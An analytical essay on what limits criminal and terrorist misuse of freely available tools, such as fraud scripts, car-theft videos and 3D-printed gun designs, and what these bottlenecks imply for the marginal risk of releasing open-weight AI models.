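# What limits the malicious use of freely available technology, and what this implies for open-weight AI

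## Free capabilities, misuse and bottlenecks: the basic ideas

Anyone with an internet connection can find blueprints for a working gun, the source code of working malware, and a market where anonymous sellers offer drugs. These are freely available capabilities, meaning tools, files, methods and services that people can obtain at little cost and without permission. They now include open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once its weights have been released.

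Having a tool is only part of doing harm with it. A person must want to do the harm, obtain the tool, make it work, reach victims, in many cases collect money, and avoid arrest. This sequence is a misuse chain. Making the tool work often takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and written instructions do not convey. The bottleneck is the step that currently limits how much harm results. While it remains the bottleneck, making any other step easier changes little.

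### The gap between possible and actual harm

People who doubt the alarm about free tools often argue that the tools have been available for years, and that we would already see far more harm if they were as dangerous as feared.

Security researchers have found the same puzzle across the internet. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain an "enormous gap between potential and actual harm". Most users get through each year apparently unharmed, although many of their habits look easy to exploit. Part of the explanation is that users far outnumber attackers. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Herley observed that even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would face two billion users, or a thousand each.

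Economics also limits attacks. An attacker who wants money has to gain more than they spend on average, counting failed attempts and the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. An attack can therefore be easy to carry out against one person and still lose money for anyone who tries to make a living from it.

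This explanation only partly supports the doubters. A low level of harm is good evidence that some step in the chain is holding offenders back, but it does not show which step, and the next free tool may make that step easier. Herley's argument also covers only attackers who want a profit, while someone who wants to hurt people, or to humiliate one person, can accept a loss.

Harm is high in some areas. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates from its household survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before and part of a longer rise since 2017. Computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, has fallen over the longer term. There were an estimated 817,000 incidents in the latest year, up 23% on the year before but 54% below the year to March 2017. People committing either type of crime had the same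 internet and much the same free tools, so the tools alone cannot explain either trend.

### Three meanings of "marginal"

People who find the record reassuring often call the misuse of free tools "marginal". This can mean that only a small share of crimes of a given type involve the tool, that the total harm done with it is small, or that it adds little to the harm that would have happened anyway. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

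In a hypothetical country with 1,000 burglaries a year, burglars use a free lock-picking guide in 900 of them. Without the guide, they would have broken a window in 880 of those cases. The guide's share of burglaries is therefore 90%, but it adds only 20. A free program that opens electronic locks is used in only 50 burglaries, none of which would have happened without it. Its share is 5%, but it adds 50 burglaries, so ranking the two by share would put the less harmful one first.

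A small share of losses can also be a large sum. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. A method responsible for 1% of those losses would have cost victims about $210 million.

Decisions about whether to release something should depend on its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway with the tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the term into the debate on open AI models, using closed models and older technology such as web search as the baseline. Uplift is how much a tool raises one person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with what that person could use otherwise.

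### Six steps in the growth of a crime

To find what limits misuse, we can use the list of factors in *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. In its account, a new type of crime needs an enabler, meaning some infrastructure or circumstance that creates the opportunity. Newcomers must overcome barriers to entry. Those who do so look for pathways to scale, which are ways of going from a few victims to many, and run into bottlenecks that slow this growth. They get further when defenders are absent or ineffective. Finally, a type of misuse reaches saturation when it stops growing because victims, targets or buyers run short.

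The four researchers note on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), that a malware gang, unlike a legitimate business, cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must pay for every new product out of its profits. They liken this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) apply the same six steps to criminals' use of AI. They add that no institution shelters a young criminal venture from predatory competitors, and that news of what works spreads poorly. Many technically sound criminal ideas probably fail for these reasons.

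A barrier to entry is what a newcomer must overcome to begin committing a crime, while a bottleneck is what stops an established offender from growing. A free tool usually lowers the barrier to entry. Many more people may then take up the crime without much change in the total amount committed, if they all get stuck at the same later step.

Advance-fee fraud by email illustrates these steps. The fraudster writes to strangers with news of a fortune, perhaps from a Nigerian prince, and asks for a fee to release it. When a victim pays, the fraudster asks for another fee and never delivers the fortune.

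The enablers are email, which reaches people in every country at almost no cost, and payment services that send money abroad and do not reverse the transfers. The barrier to entry is low because a beginner needs only an account, a list of addresses and a story. Hughes and colleagues note that ready-made fraud scripts circulate in underground communities, so the story is also a freely available capability.

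Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost per target falls as the number of targets grows. Spam is scalable because doubling the number of recipients adds very little to the total cost. If only one person in a million believes the offer, an online population of two billion still contains 2,000 people who do.

The bottleneck is dealing with the people who reply. Each one needs individual attention, perhaps for weeks, so the work grows in proportion to the number of victims. In Herley's terms, the fraud starts as a scalable attack and becomes a non-scalable one. Sending more emails brings more replies, but some come from people who will never pay, and each of those wastes hours of the scammer's time.

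Herley calculates how hard it is for a fraudster to sort good prospects from bad. Let *d* be the fraction of people who are worth the effort, and *T* the fraction of attempts that must pay off for the fraudster to stay in business. When *d* is small, the fraudster needs a visible sign that is about *T*/*d* times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Even after decades of refinement, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it. A reply to an implausible email is a fairly good sign of this kind, which helps to explain how the fraud can be profitable.

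Defenders can easily spot the mass mailing because it goes to millions of people, and mail providers filter much of it out. They do worse against the private correspondence that follows. The fraudster and the victim often live in different countries, and a single loss seldom justifies an international investigation. Defenders achieve the most by acting at a control point, a step that many offenders depend on and few suppliers provide, because this affects all of those offenders. The usual objection is that offenders who lose a tool, market or target may move to another, which is called displacement.

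Advance-fee fraud saturates because few people believe it. Fraudsters are all looking for the same people, some of whom have already lost their money or become wary. US figures are consistent with this. IC3 (2026) reports 7,762 complaints of advance-fee fraud in 2025, about 0.8% of just over a million complaints. It reports 191,561 complaints of phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender) or spoofing, and 72,984 of investment fraud. IC3 counts lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance frauds separately, though many of these also ask for a fee. Including all 5,623 of them would raise the share to 1.3%.

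Investment fraud also takes patient work on each victim, yet it has grown very large. IC3 puts 2025 losses at $8.6 billion, or roughly $118,000 per complaint. A likely reason is that labour limits a fraud only when it is expensive relative to what each victim loses. When victims lose this much, a fraudster can afford to hire people to write the messages, so the need for labour that keeps less lucrative schemes small is just an ordinary business expense.

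### Two models of a misuse chain

Whether a free tool matters depends on how the steps of the chain combine. Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate the possibilities.

In the capacity model each step can handle a certain volume, and the output of the whole chain equals the smallest of these volumes:

harm = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

A hypothetical gang can steal the passwords to 100,000 bank accounts a month but can empty only 300. Its limit is cash-out, which means turning stolen data or access into money that the thief can spend and nobody can claw back. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so the gang needs money mules, people whose bank accounts pass the stolen money on. If a free program doubled the number of stolen passwords, the gang would still empty 300 accounts, but with twice as many mules it could empty 600. Herley names the recruitment of mules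 as the limiting factor in real password theft, because a mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce.

In the hurdle model one person must clear every step, and the chances of success multiply:

chance of harm = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose somebody who wants to build and use a weapon has a 0.5 chance of finding good instructions, a 0.1 chance of making the weapon work, a 0.4 chance of getting it to the target, and a 0.5 chance of escaping notice until then. Multiplying these gives 0.01, so ten of every 1,000 people who try would succeed. If a free tool makes finding good instructions certain, that number doubles to twenty, even though finding instructions was not the hardest step.

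| Invented example | At the start | A tool doubles an easier step | A tool doubles the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity model: accounts emptied per month | 300 | 300 (more passwords) | 600 (more mules) |
| Hurdle model: successes per 1,000 people who try | 10 | 20 (better instructions) | 20 (better workmanship) |

The capacity model suits crime run as a continuing business, with many victims, a division of labour and a backlog of half-finished work at the bottleneck. A person or small group attempting a single act must manage every stage but needs to succeed only once, and the hurdle model suits that case. A long record of free tools doing little for fraud gangs is therefore weak evidence about lone attackers, who lack the spare capacity that makes a new tool useless to a gang.

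The capacity model can underestimate the effect of a free tool because it assumes that nobody can move from one step to another. If the gang has four people stealing passwords and six handling the mules, software that takes over the stealing frees four workers. If they are as good with mules as their colleagues, output rises from 300 accounts to 500, even though the software doesn't directly help with cash-out. The hurdle model can overestimate the effect. People who clear the first hurdle only because of a free tool are probably less able than those who managed without it, so a larger share of them will fail at later hurdles. Doubling the number who clear the first hurdle then less than doubles the number who finish.

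Markets can also turn a skill hurdle into a capacity limit. Crime as a service is the sale or rental of a working criminal tool with support, so that the buyer needs little skill. According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers of hard-to-use tools found customers willing to pay for help, and in time it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together. A buyer who cannot clear a hurdle alone can now pay somebody else to clear it, so the trade as a whole is limited by how many customers the sellers can serve.

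### Why misuse is hard to count

Testing any of this takes numbers, and the numbers on crime are poor in several ways that do not cancel out.

Most cases never reach official records. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an ONS estimate that victims reported one fraud in seven, and one computer misuse offence in fifteen, in the year to September 2024. The correction for unreported cases can be much larger than the reported total. In an estimate that appears in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America started from the FBI's figures for 2025 and arrived at a total more than seven times as high. The accuracy of such a large correction depends on assumptions about the victims who didn't report. For instance, if victims of small losses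 are the least likely to report them, assuming that unreported losses are as large as reported ones would inflate the total.

Official counts also change when officials or victims change their habits. ONS warns that police records are better indicators of police activity than of trends in crime. In its tables, recorded robbery rose 10% in the year to June 2026, mainly because forces got better at recording robberies of businesses, while robbery of personal property fell 7%. Similarly, a police force that starts looking for home-made guns will seize more of them whether or not anyone is making more. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that complaints to the FBI grew from 288,000 in 2015 to more than a million in 2025. Some of that growth may come from victims who have learned where to complain.

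Surveys do not rely on police records, but they have their own bias. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed that a few answers can produce most of an estimate. If one of 1,000 respondents claims to have lost $50,000, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss, or $10 billion when extrapolated to about 200 million adults. Such errors bias the estimate upward because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report less than zero. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, analysts discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

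Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observed that almost every cybercrime is publicly described as a sophisticated attack, and attributed this to incentives to present ordinary incidents that way. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the intruder seems highly skilled, and a firm that sells protection benefits when attackers seem frightening. Such accounts distort the apparent scale of misuse, and also the picture of the misuse chain, because they make technical skill look like the step that matters.

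Better counting would help with shares and totals, but estimating added harm also requires a comparison, because complaints, seizures and survey answers do not record what the offender would have done without the tool. Researchers could compare, for example, the same crime before and after a tool became free, or offenders who had the tool with offenders who did not.

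## Willingness: how many people want to do harm

Misuse starts with someone who wants to do harm. If such people are rare enough, their scarcity limits misuse, and a free tool adds little harm because hardly anyone would use it maliciously. This explanation fits terrorism fairly well but car theft poorly. Much of the difference comes from how much easier a tool can make the crime.

### Why terrorists are few

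After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials repeatedly predicted another large attack, but none had come within five years. In *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), the political scientist John Mueller asked why, if attacks were as easy as security experts said, nobody was shooting at people in shopping centres or derailing trains. He answered that almost no terrorists were in the United States, and that few elsewhere had the means or inclination to strike there.

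Mueller reached this answer by ruling out other explanations. Better security could not fully explain the lack of attacks, because the United States had also gone without international terrorist attacks in the five years before 2001, when it was doing much less to protect itself. The invasion of Afghanistan could not explain it, since the men who killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 had never been there. They planned and carried out that attack within six months, which counts against the idea that al-Qaeda was waiting for the right time to strike. Intelligence estimates in 2002 put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda terrorists and supporters in the United States, but by 2005 the FBI had not identified one true sleeper cell.

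A few quiet years in one country are weak evidence about events this rare, but broader counts are also low. In *The Missing Martyrs*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2011) asked why so few of the world's more than a billion Muslims become terrorists when violence is so easy to commit. By the book's count, as reported in UNAOC's notice, Islamist terrorists had committed at most three dozen of the 140,000 murders in the United States since September 2001. A 2017 column in Deseret News put the toll at 123 of more than 240,000 murders, or about one in 2,000.

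Kurzman also wrote that recruitment difficulties had created a "bottleneck" for suicide bombing (quoted in The Washington Times, 2011). The newspaper's reviewer replied that the threat persists even if recruits are scarce. Kurzman describes other problems besides lack of motive. Cimino's (2011) review of the book notes that its militants also miss their targets and quarrel among themselves.

For *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), Thomas Hegghammer, a Norwegian researcher on jihadism, counted jihadist plots in North America, Western Europe and Australia from 1990 to 2010, including those that failed or that police foiled. He found 106 plots and 401 plotters, or about 19 plotters a year among several hundred million people. At least 107 of the plotters had already fought abroad, which leaves roughly 300 who went straight to plotting attacks in the West. Hegghammer presents these figures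 as orders of magnitude because nobody can be sure what the suspects in a foiled plot intended.

He also found that most Western jihadists preferred to fight in foreign wars. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he attributes this mainly to norms about which violence is legitimate. Many people who would join an insurgency to defend other Muslims did not accept terrorist attacks at home.

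Norms also hold back newcomers to ordinary crime. Most people learn early that stealing and hurting others are wrong, and expect their families and friends to despise them if they do either. To start a criminal career they have to unlearn this, which is easier around people who already treat crime as normal. Having a set of instructions does little to change what they believe is wrong or how they expect others to react.

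Low counts can also reflect fear of the police. Hegghammer later gave security services much of the credit. In an essay in RealClearWorld's *War on Terror Supercharged State Power* (2021), he argues that by 2014 they had made it effectively impossible for the Islamic State to establish a base in Europe or North America. In a later passage, reproduced by the Libertarian Institute, he adds that none of the people behind attacks such as those in Madrid and Paris managed to strike more than once. His count of plotters leaves out people who would attack if there were no police, so it measures willingness at the present level of risk and effort, either of which can change.

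### What happens when access to a means changes

Some of the best evidence that effort matters comes from suicide prevention. Suicide is not malicious use of technology, but governments count deaths far more completely than crimes, and access to a method has sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to how many people were in distress. Starting in 1958, British suppliers replaced household gas containing carbon monoxide with gas that had none. Researchers call the result the "coal gas story", after a 1976 paper by the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman.

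The review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, while all suicides fell by 33%. In Birmingham, gas suicides fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, and all suicides fell from 144 in 1963 to 64 in 1970. If everyone who died by gas had been determined to die, people should have switched to other methods and the total should have stayed about the same.

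In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 10%. If suicides by other methods had stayed level, the total would have fallen by about 44%, so a rise in other methods offset roughly three quarters of the expected fall. Some people may have switched methods, or suicides by other methods may have been rising anyway. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes the British decline as having no compensating rise in other methods, which is too strong, because by one estimate in the review the rate for other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales.

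*An Urgent Need* also gives two examples from outside Europe. In Sri Lanka, suicides fell by half after the government withdrew the most toxic pesticides from sale. In Western Samoa, suicides rose after a dangerous pesticide arrived and fell after a ban, but attempts did not follow the same pattern.

The Samoan case complicates the lesson, because deaths can fall when fewer people make an attempt or when just as many do but more survive. Only a fall in attempts would be a change in willingness, and the British death figures don't show which of these happened. They do show that many people did not go on to find an equally lethal alternative, whereas fully determined people would have.

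Suicide rates can also rise when a new method spreads. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which this happened, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, with separate figures for men and women. The overall suicide rate rose in five of the six series. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, deaths by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while deaths by all other methods fell by 0.9. Switching between methods could therefore account for only about an eighth of the increase in deaths by the new method.

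### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Car theft in the United States offers a similar test, because instructions for the crime became freely available. Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. The institute, which analyses insurance claims, found that before 2020 Hyundais and Kias were stolen about as often as the average car. Then videos showing how to steal them spread on social media.

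The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021) estimated that theft claims and losses for Hyundai and Kia vehicles were over 30 times higher in Wisconsin in 2021 than in 2019, and over ten times higher in Colorado. The national theft claim rate for these vehicles kept climbing until the second half of 2023, when it reached 11.7 claims a year per 1,000 insured vehicles. This was more than 11 times the rate in early 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands (IIHS, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, 2024).

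The weakness was already years old, so thefts rose because many people learned about it. Insurance claims do not identify the thieves, and some were probably experienced thieves who switched from other makes. But switching does not easily explain a thirtyfold rise in two years, so many were probably people who would not have bothered with a car that was harder to steal.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update that stops the engine from starting without the key. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with the update had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle than eligible cars without it. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, possibly because thieves damaged cars they failed to start. The institute adjusted for the driver's age, the location and several other factors, but owners who arrange an update may also be more careful about where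 they park, so the true effect of the software could be somewhat smaller.

Thefts then fell by much more than the update can explain. Claims on eligible Hyundais fell by 71% between mid-2023 and December 2024, by which time Hyundai had updated 41% of those cars. A 46% cut in claims on the updated cars would alone have reduced the total by only about 19% (0.41 × 0.46). Thefts of cars without the update also fell. The institute suggests that publicity about the fix deterred thieves from targeting either group. Its senior vice president, Matt Moore, had predicted that thefts would drop as "the fad gets stale".

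A general fall in car theft explains another part of the decline. Thefts of all vehicles fell by 17% in 2024 and by 23% in 2025, to 659,880, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Hyundai and Kia's share of all thefts fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025. These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by about 57% over the two years, from roughly 217,000 to 92,000, while thefts of all other makes fell by about 30%. The method was still publicly known, so a large group of opportunists can evidently lose interest almost as quickly as it forms.

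### Determined people and opportunists

These cases involve two kinds of pool. A fixed pool consists of determined people who will try whatever the effort. An elastic pool consists of people who act only when acting is easy, and it is usually much larger. A free tool can affect the two pools differently, as a simple formula shows:

harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is the share who succeed, and *h* is the average harm from each success. A tool can raise *p* or *h* whether the pool is fixed or elastic. It can also raise *N*, sometimes by a large factor, but only if the pool is elastic.

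Suppose a country has 100 people who are determined to commit some crime and 100,000 who are mildly tempted. When the crime takes a month of work, all of the determined people and one in 1,000 of the tempted people attempt it, which makes 200 offenders. A free tool then cuts the work to an evening, and one in 20 of the tempted people attempts the crime. The country now has 5,100 offenders, although nobody's wishes have changed. Someone who had seen only the first 200 would have concluded that very few people wanted to commit the crime.

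This does not refute Mueller's argument, because crude attacks with ordinary weapons are already easy and remain rare. Most of what deters a potential mass murderer is the prospect of killing people, and of dying or going to prison for it. A better tool does little to remove that deterrent. An extremist who can print a gun at home still has to be willing to use it. By contrast, much of what had kept people from stealing the Hyundais and Kias was the difficulty, which the videos removed.

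Willingness is therefore a stronger limit on some misuses than on others. Far more people want a sexual image of someone they know than want to kill strangers, so a tool that makes such images easily has many more potential misusers than one that helps with killing. Experiments can miss changes in *N*. Trials that give novices AI help with biology measure whether the help makes them more successful, but the volunteers have no wish to hurt anyone.

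An attack can also change how many people are willing to support the next one. Mueller cites a Pew poll in Jordan, where the share of people with a lot of confidence in Osama bin Laden fell from 25% to less than 1% after terrorists bombed a wedding at a hotel in 2005. Sympathy is much more common than readiness to attack, but a group that loses its sympathisers has fewer people to recruit from.

### Why a few attackers can do great harm

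Even a small, fixed pool of attackers can cause a great deal of harm, because attacks differ so much in size. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006. They found that the number of deaths per attack has a heavy tail, meaning very large attacks are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. By their comparison, if American heights followed a similar pattern with roughly the same average as today, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a male giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

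In the database, 9,101 attacks killed at least one person. They killed 4.35 people on average, or about 39,600 in total. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by the database's count, about 7% of that total.

For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which multiplying the size of an attack by some factor always divides its frequency by a fixed amount. Their estimate of the exponent is 2.38, which gives

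share of these attacks with at least *x* deaths = (*x*/12)^−1.38

Doubling *x* makes attacks of at least that size about 2.6 times rarer. Since each one kills about twice as many people, the deaths fall much more slowly than the number of attacks. The formula implies roughly the following pattern:

| Deaths in the attack | Number of attacks | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12–23 | 337 | 5,500 |
| 24–47 | 129 | 4,200 |
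| 48–95 | 50 | 3,300 |
| 96–191 | 19 | 2,500 |
| 192 or more | 12 | 8,300 |

The 547 attacks in the table are 6% of all deadly attacks, but they account for about 24,000 deaths, or 60% of the total. The last row contains about 12 attacks but about a fifth of all deaths. About 3,000 of the deaths in that row reflect the chance of an attack larger than any on record. Without those 3,000, the attacks in the table would still account for just over half of all deaths.

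Such estimates are least certain for the largest attacks, because so few have happened. A later paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), fitted 100 power laws to resampled versions of a similar database to show how much the curve could vary. The basic pattern seems more reliable, since Clauset and colleagues found it across different types of weapon and in countries at different levels of economic development.

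With a tail like this, a run of quiet years is weak evidence of safety. Mueller's 2006 count of deaths, for example, starts just after the attacks of September 2001, the largest in the database. He observed that al-Qaeda and similar groups had since killed few people outside Afghanistan and Iraq, not many more than drown in American bathtubs in one year. In *How Safe Are We?*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) still considered the danger very limited, though they acknowledged that the 2001 attacks had for a time "severely challenged" this view.

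Mueller also calculated that if an attack on that scale happened every three months for five years, an individual American's chance of dying in one would be only about one in 5,000. But those 20 attacks would kill about 55,000 people, more than died in all the attacks that Clauset and colleagues studied. The rarity of attackers keeps most people safe most of the time, but it does not limit the total number of deaths. A tool that enabled a single attack with 500 deaths would add as many deaths as one that led to 115 more attacks of average size.

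### Aum Shinrikyo: willing, rich and mostly unsuccessful

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale, and it had money and trained scientists. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. That death toll only just places it in the first row of the table above.

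The cult's biological programme achieved even less. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that it never produced a weapon capable of mass casualties, despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. He infers that such weapons may be far harder to make than many had claimed. The cult's failure shows that money and intent were not enough, though it cannot show how a better-run group would have done.

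Aum is a hard case for the view that motive is the scarcest input. Its members were willing to kill, and their bottleneck was turning money and expertise into a working weapon. If a tool had helped with that step, their motives would not have limited the extra harm. The scarcity of motive protects the public only by making such groups rare.

Bleek points out in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that failure did not put the cult off either. Persistence matters because repeated attempts make at least one success more likely. If each independent attempt had a 5% chance of success, a group that made ten would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a group may learn from its mistakes or keep repeating them.

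Bleek describes Aum's programme as the most extensive known of any non-state group. He knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the 2001 anthrax letters to American media and politicians. Having only two known cases fits the view that very few people want to do this, but two cases are far too few to show how likely the next group would be to succeed with better tools.

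## Skill: 3D-printed firearms

Skill limits misuse when enough people who want to hurt others, and have a tool for doing it, fail or give up because they cannot make the tool work. 3D-printed guns are a good test of this limit because their blueprints have been free since 2013, but making a usable gun still takes some skill.

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic by following a digital design. The design is an unusually complete set of instructions because the printer makes each part without a craftsman's help. Tacit knowledge matters after printing, when the builder has to judge whether a part printed well, fit the parts together, and work out why a gun that looks right does not fire. People mostly learn this from their own failures or from someone who has already succeeded.

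Skill is hard to separate from effort. *The Future is Now* (Basra, 2022) argues that printing a gun is not an easy way to get one. The builder has to choose a design, print and assemble the parts, obtain those that a printer cannot make, find ammunition and test the result, without attracting the police. Basra writes that each step "can frustrate or dissuade those less committed". A free design removes only one of these obstacles.

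### From the Liberator to the FGC-9

On 5 May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, the first gun made almost entirely of printed parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two British journalists had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. Newspapers and politicians warned that terrorists would get such guns past metal detectors and hijack planes.

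Very little happened for several years. From 2017 to 2019 there were only two known incidents anywhere in which far-right extremists, the group that has since shown the most interest, made printed guns or tried to. Most of the people who downloaded the Liberator presumably had no wish to hurt anyone, but it was also a poor weapon. Pauwels and Herbach (2024), in *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, distinguish three classes of printed gun, which differ in how much they demand of the builder:

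| Class | What the builder needs besides a printer and ammunition | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fully printed, such as the Liberator | A few small items | Often unreliable, and may last only a few shots |
| Hybrid | Metal parts that can withstand firing, and the ability to prepare and fit them | Can perform about as well as a factory-made gun |
| Printed frame with factory parts | Commercial gun parts, which many countries restrict | The most reliable, but often more expensive than a hybrid |

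Printed frames are popular in the United States, where the law usually treats only the frame or receiver as the firearm, so people can buy the other parts with little scrutiny. Builders in countries with stricter laws need a hybrid. Early hybrids still required factory-made parts or a machining workshop, so most amateurs couldn't build them.

The FGC-9, released in March 2020, changed this. It was designed for people who cannot legally buy gun parts. It came with detailed instructions, and enthusiasts helped each other with it online. The designers had already solved some of the hardest problems, so later builders did not have to. Known far-right incidents involving printed guns rose to four in 2020, eight in each of 2021 and 2022, and 11 in 2023. Most of the people who tried to make or obtain a printed gun chose an FGC-9 or a variant.

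Even so, some builders needed more than the instructions. Basra describes a Swedish white nationalist who bought a printer in January 2021 and tried to make three models of semi-automatic gun. He asked questions in the chat rooms of the main printed-gun community, which he visited 129 times in about five months under one of his usernames. He never mentioned his views, so the moderators apparently didn't know about them. When police arrested him that November, they found parts for all three models around his house. Online communities can therefore teach some of what the instructions leave out, including to people they would rather not help.

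### Attacks and war

In October 2019 a German white nationalist attacked a synagogue in Halle with home-made weapons. He had written that he wanted to show improvised guns were viable. According to Basra, he could not get past a locked door, his guns repeatedly malfunctioned and his explosives were ineffective. He killed two people nearby, but even the far right considered the attack a failure. The only printed part of his main gun was cosmetic, so the attack is better evidence about home gunsmithing than about printing.

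Rebel groups fighting Myanmar's military government have had more success. The FGC-9 has become an important weapon for them, and they use it in ambushes. An armed movement can have its most capable people build guns for everyone else, so most of its fighters never need to learn how. It also has a strong reason to accept a mediocre weapon, because ordinary guns are scarce.

In 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*, reports that police believe the killer probably used a printed gun. People had feared a high-profile assassination like this since 2013, and it took only one person who could overcome every obstacle. It is less clear whether the killer needed a printed gun, since ordinary guns are plentiful in the United States. Printing may have mattered more because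 it avoided a record of purchase.

### How common printed guns are

At least 35 incidents worldwide between January 2017 and the start of June 2024 involved far-right extremists and printed guns. In 12 of these, the suspects had only the design files. Nineteen of the 35 were part of a violent plot, and in 13 of those, printed guns were the only firearms the suspects planned to use. These figures are a minimum because the police and the press sometimes fail to recognise a printed gun.

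A count of printed-gun cases alone cannot show how often extremists choose printing over other ways of getting a gun. Pauwels and Herbach collected 118 cases from January 2019 to April 2024 in which right-wing extremists in Europe had acquired, tried to acquire, possessed or used firearms of any kind. In 95 of them, they found out how the suspects had got or tried to get the guns.

| How the suspects got or sought guns | Cases | Share of the 95 |
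|---|---|---|
| Legally, including imitation guns | 41 | 43% |
| By making or converting them | 31 | 33% |
| From the illegal market or by smuggling | 15 | 16% |
| By theft, or from an acquaintance | 12 | 13% |

Some suspects used more than one method, and the table leaves out illegal acquisitions that fit none of its rows. The top row also overstates how common legal guns were. Twenty cases involved imitation weapons such as airsoft guns, so as few as 21 may have involved a legally held real firearm. Home manufacture and conversion were therefore at least about as common as legal purchase, and about twice as common as purchase on the illegal market.

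Printing played some part in 17 of the 31 cases of home manufacture, or 18% of all 95 cases. Suspects in ten of the 17 produced a printed gun or a component. Suspects in some of the other seven had only searched for or shared designs, so more than half of those who tried to print may have succeeded. This counts against the idea that printing is beyond most amateurs. However, people who gave up early are less likely to have been noticed, and producing a component doesn't show that someone can make a working gun.

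Few of the guns used in ordinary crime are printed. Everytown (2025), an American group that campaigns for gun control, collected police data on 349,322 guns recovered in crimes in about 50 cities over five years. The 20 cities that counted printed guns throughout recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*, which describes printed guns as still a small part of the total. All the cities together recovered about 70,000 guns a year. If the 20 cities accounted for half of these, roughly 1% of the crime guns they recovered in 2024 were printed.

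The proportion in New Zealand is similar. NZ Herald's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026) reports that police there seized two printed guns in 2022 and 87 in 2025. Total seizures rose from 5,839 to 6,760 in that time, so the printed share rose from about 0.03% to 1.3%. Pistol seizures rose by 239 in 2025, an increase almost three times the number of printed guns seized that year.

Some of this growth may come from police looking harder. New Zealand has set up a specialist firearms investigation team, and in 2025 it carried out a week of coordinated raids. American officers have probably become better at recognising printed guns. But better detection alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in American cities or a fortyfold rise in New Zealand.

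### Skill or substitution?

People may also ignore printed guns because they can get better weapons more easily. This substitution can produce the same low counts as a lack of skill. But where other guns are hard to get, printing should be common if substitution is the main reason and still rare if skill is the main limit.

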